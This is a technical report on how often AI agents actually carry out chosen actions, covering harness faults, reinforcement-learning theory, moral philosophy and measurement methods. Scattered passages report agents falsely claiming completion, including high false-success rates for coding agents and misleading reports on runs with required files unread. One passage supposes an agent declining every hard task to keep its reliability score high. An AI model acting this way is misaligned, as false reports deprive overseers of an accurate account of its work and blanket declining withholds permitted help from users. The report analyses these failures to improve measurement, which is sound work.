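# Policy enactment reliability: how often an agent's chosen action is actually carried out

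## What it means for a chosen action to be carried out

Policy enactment reliability is the rate at which an agent carries out the actions it has chosen under real working conditions. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, picks an action and takes it, such as a clerk, a warehouse robot or a program that answers customers' emails. Any of them can pick the right action and fail to carry it out. The clerk may take a phone call and forget, the robot's gripper may slip, or the program may send a command with a stray quotation mark, so that the receiving computer runs a different command or none at all.

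The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, and means the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard loop: the environment supplies a state, the agent selects an action according to its policy, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The loop uses one symbol for both the action the agent selects and the action that reaches the environment, which assumes they are the same. That is a harmless assumption for a chess program but a substantial one for a program that sends payment instructions through several layers of software. Enactment reliability measures how often this assumption holds.

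Software engineers also use "policy" to mean a written rule. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), for example, a policy is a machine-checkable rule that allows, denies or modifies a proposed action, or sends it for approval. In this report, "written rule" means a rule of this kind, and "policy" keeps its reinforcement-learning sense.

### Agents, tool calls and the harness

A large language model produces text, so it cannot carry out an action such as a refund by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as "issue refund, order 4471, 60 euros". Other software has to read that text and run the function. In their survey *Large Language Model Agent*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting agents as entities that perceive an environment, reason about goals and execute actions, and they remark that good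 plans are useless to an agent that cannot execute them.

The software around the model is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness, which builds prompts, processes answers, calls external tools and keeps track of state. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, uses a stricter definition with four requirements: a loop of reasoning, acting and observing; an interface to tools; management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the term has no single definition, and that some authors use "scaffold" for whatever engineers assemble before the model runs. This section uses "harness" in the broad sense of the software around the model.

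*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools are available or when the loop stops. Such an update can change the agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Enactment reliability therefore depends on the model, the harness and the connected systems together.

### One refund, five stages

Suppose a customer emails to say that a 60-euro kettle arrived broken, and the customer-service agent handling the complaint should refund the 60 euros. The process from email to refund has five stages: belief, decision, issued action, executed action and effect.

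The agent first looks up the order and forms a belief about it, which can be false if the records are wrong. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a merchant whose payment processor, ledger, order system and bank feed receive delayed, duplicated or missing messages, so the four disagree about the same order. In one case, the notice that a payment has settled never reaches the processor's record, and an agent that reads only that record concludes that the money has not arrived. If our agent refuses the refund for a reason like this, the failure is a false belief, which arises before enactment begins.

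Enactment reliability also excludes bad decisions made on good evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an agent that had to assess a request for a backdated subscription refund when no proof of cancellation existed. The agent made every look-up the task required and attempted no refund. Its only error was choosing to mark the request as blocked when it should have deferred it.

An agent can choose the right refund and still fail to carry it out. It may write "your refund is on its way" without sending the call. In the refund simulation of *trajectory-judge* (2026), the environment ignores the text of replies, so this message moves no money. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found that under-use of tools was the main failure on tasks that strictly require one. Models correctly judged that they needed a tool but did not call it. The agent may also send the call with the wrong amount,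 such as 600 instead of 60. Both errors are enactment failures because the choice was right but the issued action did not match it.

Enactment can also fail after the model sends a correct call. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, traced commands through five handoffs between pieces of software. In one test, 13 language models each had to save a change to a code repository with a message containing quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but launching it on Windows mangled the quotation marks, and the saved message was correct in only one of 39 runs. In 19 of the runs, the agent nonetheless reported success.

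The last stage is the action's effect. If the refund executes exactly as chosen but the bank returns the money because the customer has closed the account, the customer is no better off. The agent still did what it decided to do, so this is not an enactment failure on the definition used here. In *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking*, Bergstra (2018) makes a similar distinction for decisions in general, separating the decision outcome (a storable piece of information, such as a plan or a command) from putting that outcome into effect, and both from the effects that follow. A payments company could instead define the action as "the customer receives 60 euros", but its reliability figure would then depend partly on how banks behave.

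### The definition

Enactment reliability is a conditional probability:

P(action executed as chosen | action chosen, operating conditions)

Checking that an action was carried out as chosen requires a way to tell whether the chosen and executed actions are the same. Comparing their text is unreliable because two differently written commands can mean the same thing. Yang and colleagues instead used the receiving program's own parser to check whether the action had changed. Plain text comparison wrongly flagged 15 of 35 unchanged pairs as changed.

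The operating conditions are the load, faults, delays, interfaces and length of work under which people use the system, and the number means little without them. In recorded work sessions on Windows, Yang and colleagues found that the command tool of Claude Code, a coding agent from the company Anthropic, changed 12.0% of the commands with features that put them at risk, such as doubled backslashes or great length. On Linux, the same product and three others delivered all 1,779 tested commands intact. (The 12.0% is also a share of a selected group. Over all 47,828 shell commands in the Windows sessions, from two coding agents, the changed ones come to about 2.5%.)

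"Policy enactment reliability" is not a standard term, and a search for it finds very little. Yang and colleagues call their property intent-execution correspondence. Control theorists and roboticists write about execution or actuation uncertainty. *Finite Reliability Representations* (2026), for instance, defines a channel that gives the probability of each executed action for each commanded one, which is nearly the definition above in matrix form. Researchers who study plans use "plan adherence" for the degree to which executed actions complete the steps of a declared plan. Language model researchers describe a knowing-doing gap, as in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), or a belief-action gap. Shen, Qu and colleagues use a word close to "enactment" in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but they study how AI-mediated decisions fare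 in whole organisations rather than single actions. These literatures cite each other less than their shared subject would suggest, and their measures are not interchangeable.

Enactment can fail by omission, when the chosen action never happens. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one Windows harness ran 30 of 31 multi-line commands as empty programs. Enactment can also fail by substitution, when something else happens instead, as with 600 euros instead of 60. It can also fail by delay. In Sharma's simulation, goods that miss the shipping deadline can no longer ship because the customer has cancelled. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler form of delay in agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, where the screen changes after the agent looks at it but before it clicks, so a click that would have been correct is now wrong.

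The formula misses actions that are carried out without being chosen. Suppose a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, and the harness automatically sends the refund again. The chosen refund happened, so it counts as a success in the conditional probability, even though the customer received 120 euros instead of 60. The second refund has no choice to condition on, so actions like it must be counted separately, per hour or per task.

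A false completion occurs when an agent reports an action as done when it was not. This is a fault in addition to the failure to carry out the action. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support bot whose reply is refused by the messaging gateway, and the wrong response is to report the reply as posted. The refusal is an enactment failure whatever the bot says next, but a false report hides it.

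### Neighbouring qualities

Decision quality is how good the chosen action is, given what the agent could know. The same benchmark has a task with two customer accounts that look alike. If the agent settles on the wrong account and refunds it, the decision was bad and the enactment perfect. If it settles on the right account and copies the wrong number into the call, the reverse holds. The payment record is identical in both cases. (Psychologists call the first kind of error a mistake and the second a slip.)

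An action's outcome depends partly on luck, not only on whether the action was carried out. One of the nine hand-written programs that Sharma tested shipped goods at the first sign of a payment, before anyone could know whether the payment would settle. It ranked second in accuracy, at 65.7%, because most payments do settle. But when Sharma scored the programs on pairs of orders that looked identical at the moment of decision and ended differently, it lost the most money. The program had carried out its choices throughout.

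A lack of capability is harder to distinguish from an enactment failure. In another task from the enterprise benchmark, the user asks for a goodwill credit, but no connected tool can issue one. An agent that decides to issue the credit will fail every time. It seems fairest to call that a bad decision if the agent could see its list of tools, and to reserve "enactment failure" for actions the system is supposed to be able to perform.

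An agent can behave consistently across repeated attempts and still fail to carry out its chosen action each time. In the recorded sessions, the Windows launch of Claude Code changed every command of 8,000 characters or more, so the system was entirely consistent for those commands but its enactment reliability was zero.

The refund tool in *trajectory-judge* checks that the order exists, that it hasn't already been refunded, and that the amount is positive and no more than the order total, but it doesn't check eligibility. A refund that passes these checks is therefore carried out, and counts as enacted, even if the written rules forbid it. Safeguards that block actions are a bigger problem for the measure. Suppose a company blocks large refunds until a manager approves them. Each block lowers the enactment rate even though the safeguard is working as intended. Reports of the rate should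 count these blocks separately, because otherwise adding a safeguard will make the system look less reliable.

### Two agents

Suppose agent A picks the right action 95% of the time and carries out 90% of the actions it picks. Agent B picks the right action 90% of the time and carries out 99% of the actions it picks. A carries out the right action in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases and B in 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1%, so B does the right thing more often even though A chooses it more often.

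Multiplying the rates assumes independence, meaning that execution fails equally often on right and wrong choices. That could easily be false, for instance if the right action tends to be longer and more complicated. In this example it hardly matters. A would carry out the right action 85% of the time if all its execution failures fell on right choices, and 90% if as many as possible fell on wrong ones. B's range is 89% to 90%. A comes out ahead only if it is near the top of its range and B is below the top of its own, and then by at most one point.

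But B also carries out more wrong actions, in 9.9% of cases compared with A's 4.5%, because it reliably executes bad choices as well as good ones. Ranking two agents therefore requires some view of how bad each kind of error is, in addition to their enactment reliability. If A's and B's execution failures are plain omissions, A is the better agent once a wrong refund is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a missing one.

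Yang and colleagues report something like this reversal among real models, which they tested on 135 chains of dependent tool calls. With calls delivered directly as structured data, Qwen2.5-72B answered 29 more chains correctly than Hermes-3, another open model. On two Windows launches that alter commands, it fell 2 and 3 chains behind. The alterations explain only part of this drop, since the Qwen models also lost ground on a control path that altered nothing but required them to write shell commands. Comparing the same launches before and after repair better isolates the effect of the alterations. After repair, Qwen2.5-72B led by 5 and 4 chains, a difference of seven chains on each launch. That is enough to reverse the order of the two models, but much smaller than the shifts of 31 and 32 chains between direct calls and the unrepaired launches.

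### Where the decision ends

All of this assumes that the agent decides at a particular moment, as a manager does when signing a form. Bergstra warns against assuming this in other cases. For example, we can't conclude that anyone decided to evacuate a building just because people evacuated it.

Yang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by treating the call that the model emits as its intent, so that they can separate the model's errors from the software's. The 600-euro refund described above was an enactment failure because the agent had settled on 60, but under their definition it is a wrong intent that the software carried out as written.

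One could instead look for the decision inside the neural network. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to predict whether a model would call a tool. The probes were highly accurate before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along or against the "call a tool" direction reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, place the decision later. They interrupted a model's reasoning at many points in a grid-world puzzle and forced it to pick a move. The preferred move changed six times on average, then stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a choice, the preference had nearly always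 settled earlier, typically by about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Such readings are easy to over-interpret. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed a model just before it named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. The probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. A probe can therefore pick up the word that is about to appear and be mistaken for evidence of a settled choice. The problem is not universal, since Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to read than the next mention in another model on another task. It also applies less to the early tool-call result, where no answer was about to appear and the intervention changed behaviour. Even there, though, the early reading agreed with the reading at the end of reasoning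 only a little over 80% of the time. Defining the decision as whatever the probe reads at the start would make a poor measure, because it would count every time the model reconsiders and picks something better as a failure to enact its decision.

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) shows that the calculated value of an action depends on where the analyst draws the line between agent and environment, even though many learning algorithms behave identically wherever it is drawn. Likewise, moving the end of the decision changes which of the refund agent's failures count as bad choices and which as bad execution, but not what the agent does. A sensible convention is to draw the line at the last point where an outsider can read the choice, such as a declared plan or a stated conclusion, or at the emitted call if there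 is neither. Two published rates are comparable only if they were measured with the line in the same place.

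## Theory: models in which the executed action can differ from the chosen one

The Markov decision process (MDP) formalizes reinforcement learning's standard loop of states, actions and rewards. It adds a probability for each next state after each action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. Like the loop, an MDP treats the chosen action as the executed one, so enactment reliability is 1 by assumption.

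Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop the assumption that the chosen action is always executed. Their modified-action MDP includes a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which these two policies are the same. For example, P_A can represent a damaged actuator or the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit cheap hardware.

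If the policy always picks the same action in a given state, enactment reliability in that state is the probability that P_A assigns to that action. If the policy randomises, measuring reliability requires matching each executed action with the choice behind it, because the virtual and empirical policies can be identical even when choices aren't carried out. For example, if a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, and a crossed wire reverses every turn, both policies are half left and half right, yet the robot never makes the turn it chose.

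### A bold action and a cautious one

Suppose an agent can take a bold action, which pays 10 if it goes through and -50 if it slips, or a cautious one, which pays 6 if it goes through and 0 if it slips. Let e be the enactment reliability of both. The expected payoffs are:

bold: 10e - 50(1 - e) = 60e - 50

cautious: 6e

The bold action is better when 60e - 50 is greater than 6e, so when e is above 50/54, or about 0.926. At e = 0.90 the bold action is worth 4 and the cautious one 5.4. At e = 0.95 they are worth 7 and 5.7.

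Decision quality and enactment reliability can't be scored completely separately. An agent that always chooses the bold action chooses badly when reliability is 0.90 and well when it is 0.95, though its policy is the same. Repairing the harness could therefore turn its bad decisions into good ones without changing the model. To score a decision, an evaluator has to decide what reliability the agent should have assumed. Since decision quality depends on what the agent could know, it seems fair to use the reliability the agent had evidence for, which may differ from the true one.

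The best choice depends on how much slips lose as well as how often they happen. Suppose only one bold slip in ten loses 50 and the other nine lose nothing. The average slip then loses 5, so the bold action is worth 15e - 5 and beats the cautious action whenever e is above 5/9, or about 0.556. An agent with a reliability of 0.8 should be cautious in the first case and bold in the second.

### Which learning rules account for slips

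When an agent learns by trial and error, its slips in execution affect the rewards it receives. Langlois and Everitt show that whether it learns to account for these slips depends on the learning rule.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves one estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In Langlois and Everitt's version, the agent updates the estimate for the executed action. In the bold-or-cautious example, a slip that loses 50 therefore lowers the estimate for the accidental action and leaves the estimate for the bold action at 10, so the agent keeps choosing the bold action however often it slips. More generally, Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values that would be correct if nothing ever modified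 the agent's actions, provided that training covers every action in every state infinitely often.

Sarsa is a similar method that looks ahead to the action the agent's own policy will take next, rather than to the best one. That action could be either the chosen or the executed one, so Langlois and Everitt study both versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the chosen action and, like Q-learning, ignores slips. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action. It learns to avoid states in which it will later slip, but still ignores the chance of a slip in the action it is about to take. The equations behind Empirical Sarsa don't always have a solution. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward. They account for slips at every step because they judge whole policies by their results, without assigning credit to single actions.

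Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods on a grid world called Whisky-Gold, in which the agent walks to a goal and may step on a bottle of whisky on the way. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes the agent's later moves likely to be random, with a bias away from the goal. After 100 million training steps, agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa headed for the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. Because the environment is tiny, the result is better read as an illustration of the theorems than as evidence about real robots.

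The same Q-learning agent would learn to avoid the whisky if its training data recorded the action it chose instead of the action it executed. The stumbling would then count as part of how the environment responds to a choice, which Q-learning does learn. Two teams could therefore run the same algorithm on the same robot and get opposite behaviour because one logged the commands and the other logged the motor readings.

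Language-model training can involve a mismatch similar to the one between virtual and empirical policies. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EPRO* that developers often use one piece of software to generate a model's responses and another to update its parameters. Both load the same parameters, but differences in numerical precision and implementation give them slightly different probabilities for the next token. The policy being trained therefore differs slightly from the one generating the responses. Checking the generating policy after every update would take a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues predict it from its last observed state and the changes in the trained policy since then. They found that the prediction gets worse as updates accumulate, and their method makes smaller updates where the prediction seems unreliable. For each of four models, the method had the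 highest average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks among those they compared. The mismatch is between probabilities, not between a particular choice and a particular action, so no single token counts as an enactment failure.

### Planning for the worst slip

A designer who expects slips can build them into the problem the agent solves. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) does this by adding an adversary. The agent's action is executed with probability 1 - α, and the adversary picks the action instead with probability α. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward against the most damaging adversary. Enactment reliability is at least 1 - α, and can be slightly higher because the adversary may happen to pick the action the agent chose.

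Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, study the same model and suggest where such slips come from. A robot's actuator may fail, or a patient may forget or refuse the medicine that a system recommends. They write ρ for the probability of a slip and show that the value of a state under the best policy is:

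V*(s) = (1 - ρ) · max Q*(s, a) + ρ · min Q*(s, b)

The maximum is over the agent's actions and the minimum is over the adversary's. The second term is the same whatever the agent chooses, so at the last step of a task the best choice doesn't depend on ρ. The bold-or-cautious example differs because the harm from a slip there depended on which action the agent was attempting, whereas here the adversary can always choose the most harmful action.

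In Liu and colleagues' model, the effect appears one step earlier. Suppose the agent must first choose between a ledge, where the best action gives a reward of 10 and the worst gives -50, and a corridor, where the rewards are 6 and 0. The expected reward is 10(1 - ρ) - 50ρ on the ledge and 6(1 - ρ) in the corridor, so the agent should take the ledge only if ρ is below 4/54, or about 0.074, the same threshold as before. Once on the ledge, the agent can do nothing about slips except try the best action. Empirical Sarsa would handle this case correctly because the danger lies in a future step, but Q-learning would choose the ledge even when ρ is above this threshold.

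Planning for slips need not take much more data. Liu and colleagues prove that the amount of data their algorithm needs grows at the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from logarithmic factors. But their algorithm trains in a simulator and assumes the slip probability is known, so a designer who doesn't know how often a deployed system slips would have to measure that first.

Tessler and colleagues' second model is for actions that are quantities, such as a force or a distance. The adversary disturbs every action, so the executed action is (1 - α) times the agent's action plus α times the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues compare the first model to a sudden push and this one to a constant force, as when a robot is heavier than its designers assumed. Nearly every action is slightly off, so enactment reliability would be close to zero if "carried out as chosen" meant an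 exact match. For quantities, the definition therefore needs a stated tolerance, such as "within one centimetre".

The first model also always has a best policy that picks a single action in each state, whereas in the second the agent may have to randomise. For example, suppose α is 0.1 and a robot on a line can try to move up to one metre in either direction, earning one point for each metre it ends up from its starting place. If the robot always tries to go a full metre right, the adversary pushes left and the robot ends up 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8 metres away. If the robot tosses a coin between left and right, the same push leaves it 0.8 metres away half the time and a full metre away the other half, for an average of 0.9. The adversary can't do any better by pushing right. Randomising doesn't help in the first model because the adversary replaces the robot's action entirely, so it doesn't need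 to guess what the robot was trying to do.

Real faults are not adversarial, but researchers commonly use an adversary to stand in for natural errors such as actuator noise, as *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), notes. A policy prepared for the worst slip has a guarantee that also covers every other slip at the same rate, but it can be far too cautious. In the example where only one bold slip in ten was harmful, an agent that treated every slip as harmful would wrongly refuse the bold action at any reliability between 0.556 and 0.926. However, Tessler and colleagues found, to their surprise, that training against an adversary improved the performance of simulated robots even when nothing disturbed them, so some of the caution may not reduce performance.

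### The trembling hand

Game theorists studied slips much earlier. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed a refinement of the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In his model, each player has a small chance of playing any available strategy by accident, as if their hand trembled. An equilibrium is "trembling-hand perfect" if it is the limit of equilibria of games with these trembles as the chance of trembling shrinks to zero.

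A small game shows how the possibility of slips can rule out an equilibrium. Two players each choose "open" or "guarded". If the other player is open, you get 2 whatever you do. If the other player is guarded, you get 1 for being guarded and 0 for being open. Both players being open is a Nash equilibrium that gives each of them 2, because neither can gain by switching. Now suppose the other player intends to be open but ends up guarded with probability ε. Your expected payoff is 2(1 - ε) if you are open and 2(1 - ε) + ε if you are guarded, so guarded is better for any ε above zero. The only equilibrium that survives is both players being guarded, which gives each of them 1, half of what they would get if both were open.

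Selten used trembles to choose among equilibria, not to estimate how often anyone slips, so they are of little help in deciding what to do at a reliability of 0.9. Later versions changed the assumptions about slips. In Roger Myerson's "proper equilibrium", players make a mistake much less often if it would lower their payoff more. This would favor the bold action if it were true of machines, but a program that mangles quotation marks is just as likely to mangle them in a large payment as in a small one. In Eric van Damme's "quasi-perfect equilibrium", each player allows for other players' future mistakes but assumes they will make none themselves, even if they have already made some.

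### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have long disputed whether an agent should make that last assumption about itself. The standard case is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reviews it, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't review it, the student gets no offer. The professor is able to review the paper, but if she agrees, she won't do it.

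Actualists hold that what she ought to do now depends on what she would do later, so she should decline. Possibilists hold that it depends on what she could do later, and since agreeing is part of the best thing she can do, she should agree.

The best argument for actualism is that the possibilist's answer leads to the worst result. If the professor agrees to write the review, as possibilists say she ought to, she won't write it and the student will end up with nothing. Possibilists have to give this answer however terrible the result. A friend who knew her habits would tell her to decline. Possibilists have replied that good advice needn't be true. Fred Feldman's example is a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on his turning right, you should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. Possibilists can also say that the professor ought to agree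 and write the review, but that she ought to decline given that she won't write it. This is a fair reply, but the conditional advice to decline is what she needs when she answers the student.

The best argument for possibilism is that actualism excuses people from duties because of their own faults. The professor's laziness is enough to free her from a duty to help the student. Or suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, even though he could kill nobody on either day. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today. That is hard to accept when the only obstacle to killing nobody is his own free choice tomorrow.

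Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they accept much of this. They think that the professor ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write. She can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their defence that she can still do everything she ought. If she did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write after saying yes, so the reason to say no would disappear. A second passage, in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), explains that they allow both claims because what she ought to do depends on whether the options are just yes and no or whole courses of action. An obvious objection is that this doesn't tell her which answer to give the student.

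On Douglas Portmore's view, securitism, what the professor should do depends on what she can secure now. If a firm decision today would lead her to write the review, she should agree to write it and make that decision. If no intention she could form today would last, she should plan around her later failure as she would plan around somebody else's. Critics object that this still excuses people with bad enough characters.

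The dispute seems much easier to settle for slips than for broken resolutions. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, says his view is concerned with what an agent can control. When a gripper drops one box in twenty, the drops aren't a failure of will, and routing fragile boxes elsewhere doesn't excuse any wrongdoing. The encyclopedia mentions that a lack of dexterity can also make it true that an agent would fail, but it concentrates on moral character because actualists and possibilists disagree most there. For mechanical failures, actualists seem right that an agent should take into account how reliably it will carry out its choice.

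Possibilists do have a valid point about assessment, though, because an agent can easily carry out a decision to decline a task. An agent that turned down every difficult task because it expected to fail would have excellent enactment reliability and, by actualist standards, might be choosing well. It would still be much less useful than an agent with the fault repaired, so assessors need to report its score alongside some account of what it declined.

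Most of this literature assumes that there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* instead leaves her future choices open. Putting a probability on them turns her problem into another version of the bold-or-cautious example. Suppose agreeing pays 10 if she writes the review and -50 if she doesn't, and declining pays 6 for certain. She should agree if her chance of writing it is above 56/60, or about 0.933. The threshold is a little higher than before because declining is always carried out.

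### Many steps

Small failure rates become large ones over a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how quickly under two simplifying assumptions. Every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task. The chance of getting through two steps is then p × p, and the chance of getting through t steps is p^t. To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set p^t = s and take logarithms:

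t = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 when p is 0.999. When p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage.

Sinha and colleagues find this encouraging, because raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. The same formula is less encouraging for anyone who needs a success rate above 50%. When p is 0.999, an agent can complete about 105 steps if it has to succeed 90% of the time, and only about 10 if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

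A step can fail because the agent chose badly or because it didn't carry out its choice. If the two are independent, the step's probability of success, p, is the probability of a right choice multiplied by enactment reliability. Under these assumptions, an agent with an enactment reliability of 0.99 has a 50% horizon of at most 69 steps, even if it always chooses correctly.

Neither assumption is very realistic, and they bias the formula in different directions. Assuming independence makes it too pessimistic about long tasks when failures cluster in certain sessions. Suppose an agent never fails in half of its sessions and has a step accuracy of 0.98 in the other half, perhaps because half of its users have a faulty interface. Its average step accuracy is 0.99, so the formula predicts that it will finish 50% of 69-step tasks and about 0.1% of 693-step tasks. It will actually finish about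 62% and 50%, although most long tasks will still fail for users with the faulty interface.

Accuracy can also fall as a task goes on, as Sinha and colleagues found in language models. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points with each step, the 50% horizon drops from 69 steps to fewer than 40. They also found that errors in a model's history make further errors more likely. If one error ruins the task, this can't shorten the horizon, because the task has already failed. But the p in the formula should then be the accuracy of a step when all the earlier ones were correct. An average over all steps, including those after a mistake, would be too low.

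Now suppose the agent can notice and repair some of its errors. Repairing nine in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many, so a step accuracy of 0.99 works like one of 0.999, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. To catch errors, the agent has to find out what was actually executed. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment with robot policies in which one version receives both the motion it commanded and the motion that resulted, and lowers the scores of candidate actions that would repeat a recent failure. Retrying helps less when the same fault will spoil every attempt, and no remedy works on an action that can't be undone.

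Compounding also changes which plan is best. Suppose one plan takes 100 steps and yields a reward of 10, another takes 20 steps and yields 6, and both yield nothing if any step fails. At a step accuracy of 0.99, the long plan has an expected reward of about 3.7 and the short one about 4.9. At 0.999, the figures are about 9.0 and 5.9. The long plan becomes better above an accuracy of about 0.9936, so an agent choosing between them needs to know its own reliability to within a fraction of a percentage point.

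## How execution failures are counted

An agent choosing between the 20-step plan and the 100-step plan has to know whether its step accuracy is above or below 0.9936. Finding out requires, for each action, a record of what the agent decided, a record of what it issued, and an independent check of the resulting state. For the kettle refund, these are the agent's plan or conclusion to refund 60 euros, the tool call as sent, and the payment processor's entry for the order.

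Without the first record, an evaluator can't detect a refund that the agent chose but never sent, or tell that a refund of 600 euros was a mistake. Without the second, the evaluator can see that a refund went wrong but not whether the model or the harness caused the error. Without the third, the evaluator has to rely on someone's claim that the refund happened. The evaluator should check the state that the action itself is meant to change, which here is the processor's entry and not the customer's bank balance.

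### Return codes and agents' reports

Software usually returns a code when it finishes, such as 0 for a command that ended without an error or 200 for a web request that the server handled. These codes do not show whether the requested action was carried out. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 commands that normally ask a question before acting, such as whether to delete a file, with the input closed so that nobody could answer. Eighteen (11.5%) returned 0 without performing the requested action. One clean-up command, for example, removed nothing. In 12 other cases the program went ahead without confirmation. One key generator, for example, wrote a key with an empty passphrase. These commands are a selected group, so 11.5% is not the rate for commands in general. Closed input is common, though. Seven of the eight harnesses in the study close it when no terminal is attached.

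Web services have a similar problem. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four versions of a query that filtered records by seniority and company size. With the size range written as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 results. With "51-200", it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no size range, so it had apparently ignored the size filter. All four calls returned code 200 and no error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a harness that checks for ignored filters by comparing result counts with and without the filter. For actions that write data, the paper proposes reading the data back.

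The agent's own report is no better. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the final database in simulated customer-service tasks. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36%), or about 6% of all 9,876 runs, the agent falsely claimed to have completed the task. This happened in 45% of failed runs for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, in which the simulated customer could also check the state. Advani thinks this independent check may explain the difference but says that more such environments are needed to establish this. For robots, *RUIBench* (2026) reports that Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in 70.9%.

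Agents also make the opposite error of not reporting a success. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), one model reached its goal in 399 episodes and failed to report it in 201 of them. An evaluator who relied on its reports would have missed about half its successes.

Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing that an evaluator could check afterwards, so the evaluator has to look for missing steps in the record of issued actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file unread. Most of the agents' reports on these incomplete runs were misleading.

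State checks can be wrong too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checks that only read the state and return true, false or unknown. The unknown result is for systems that take time to update. If a check reads the ledger too early and returns false, the harness may send the refund again and pay the customer twice. A check that only looks for the existence of an entry would wrongly pass a refund of 600 euros. *RUIBench* compared its automatic checks of robot actions with 149 human-verified labels. The checks matched the labels on 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements, so a placement rate based on the automatic check could be up to 20 points off.

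### What the published metrics count

The action execution success rate is the share of issued actions that the software executes. Zhang, Pei and Papadakis (2026) use it in *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* for an agent that reads bug reports and repeats the described steps in a web browser. They count an action as failed if it times out or if its target is unavailable, hidden, blocked or invalid. The agent's rate averaged 86.54%, but only 49.96% of its runs succeeded.

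The rate measures how often an issued action is executed. It excludes actions that the agent never issued, and it counts a click on the wrong button as a success as long as the button works. It also doesn't measure how much a failure matters. The runs averaged about 30 actions, and if a single failed action ruined a run, only about 1% of them would succeed at an 86.54% rate. Half of the runs succeeded, because the agent could often recover by trying something else.

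The measured success rate also depends on how researchers average the results. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent up to three attempts at each bug report, stopped after the first success, and averaged over all attempts. Hard reports therefore contribute more attempts than easy ones. If an agent always succeeds on one report and never on another, this method gives one success in four attempts, or 25%, even though the agent can handle half of the reports.

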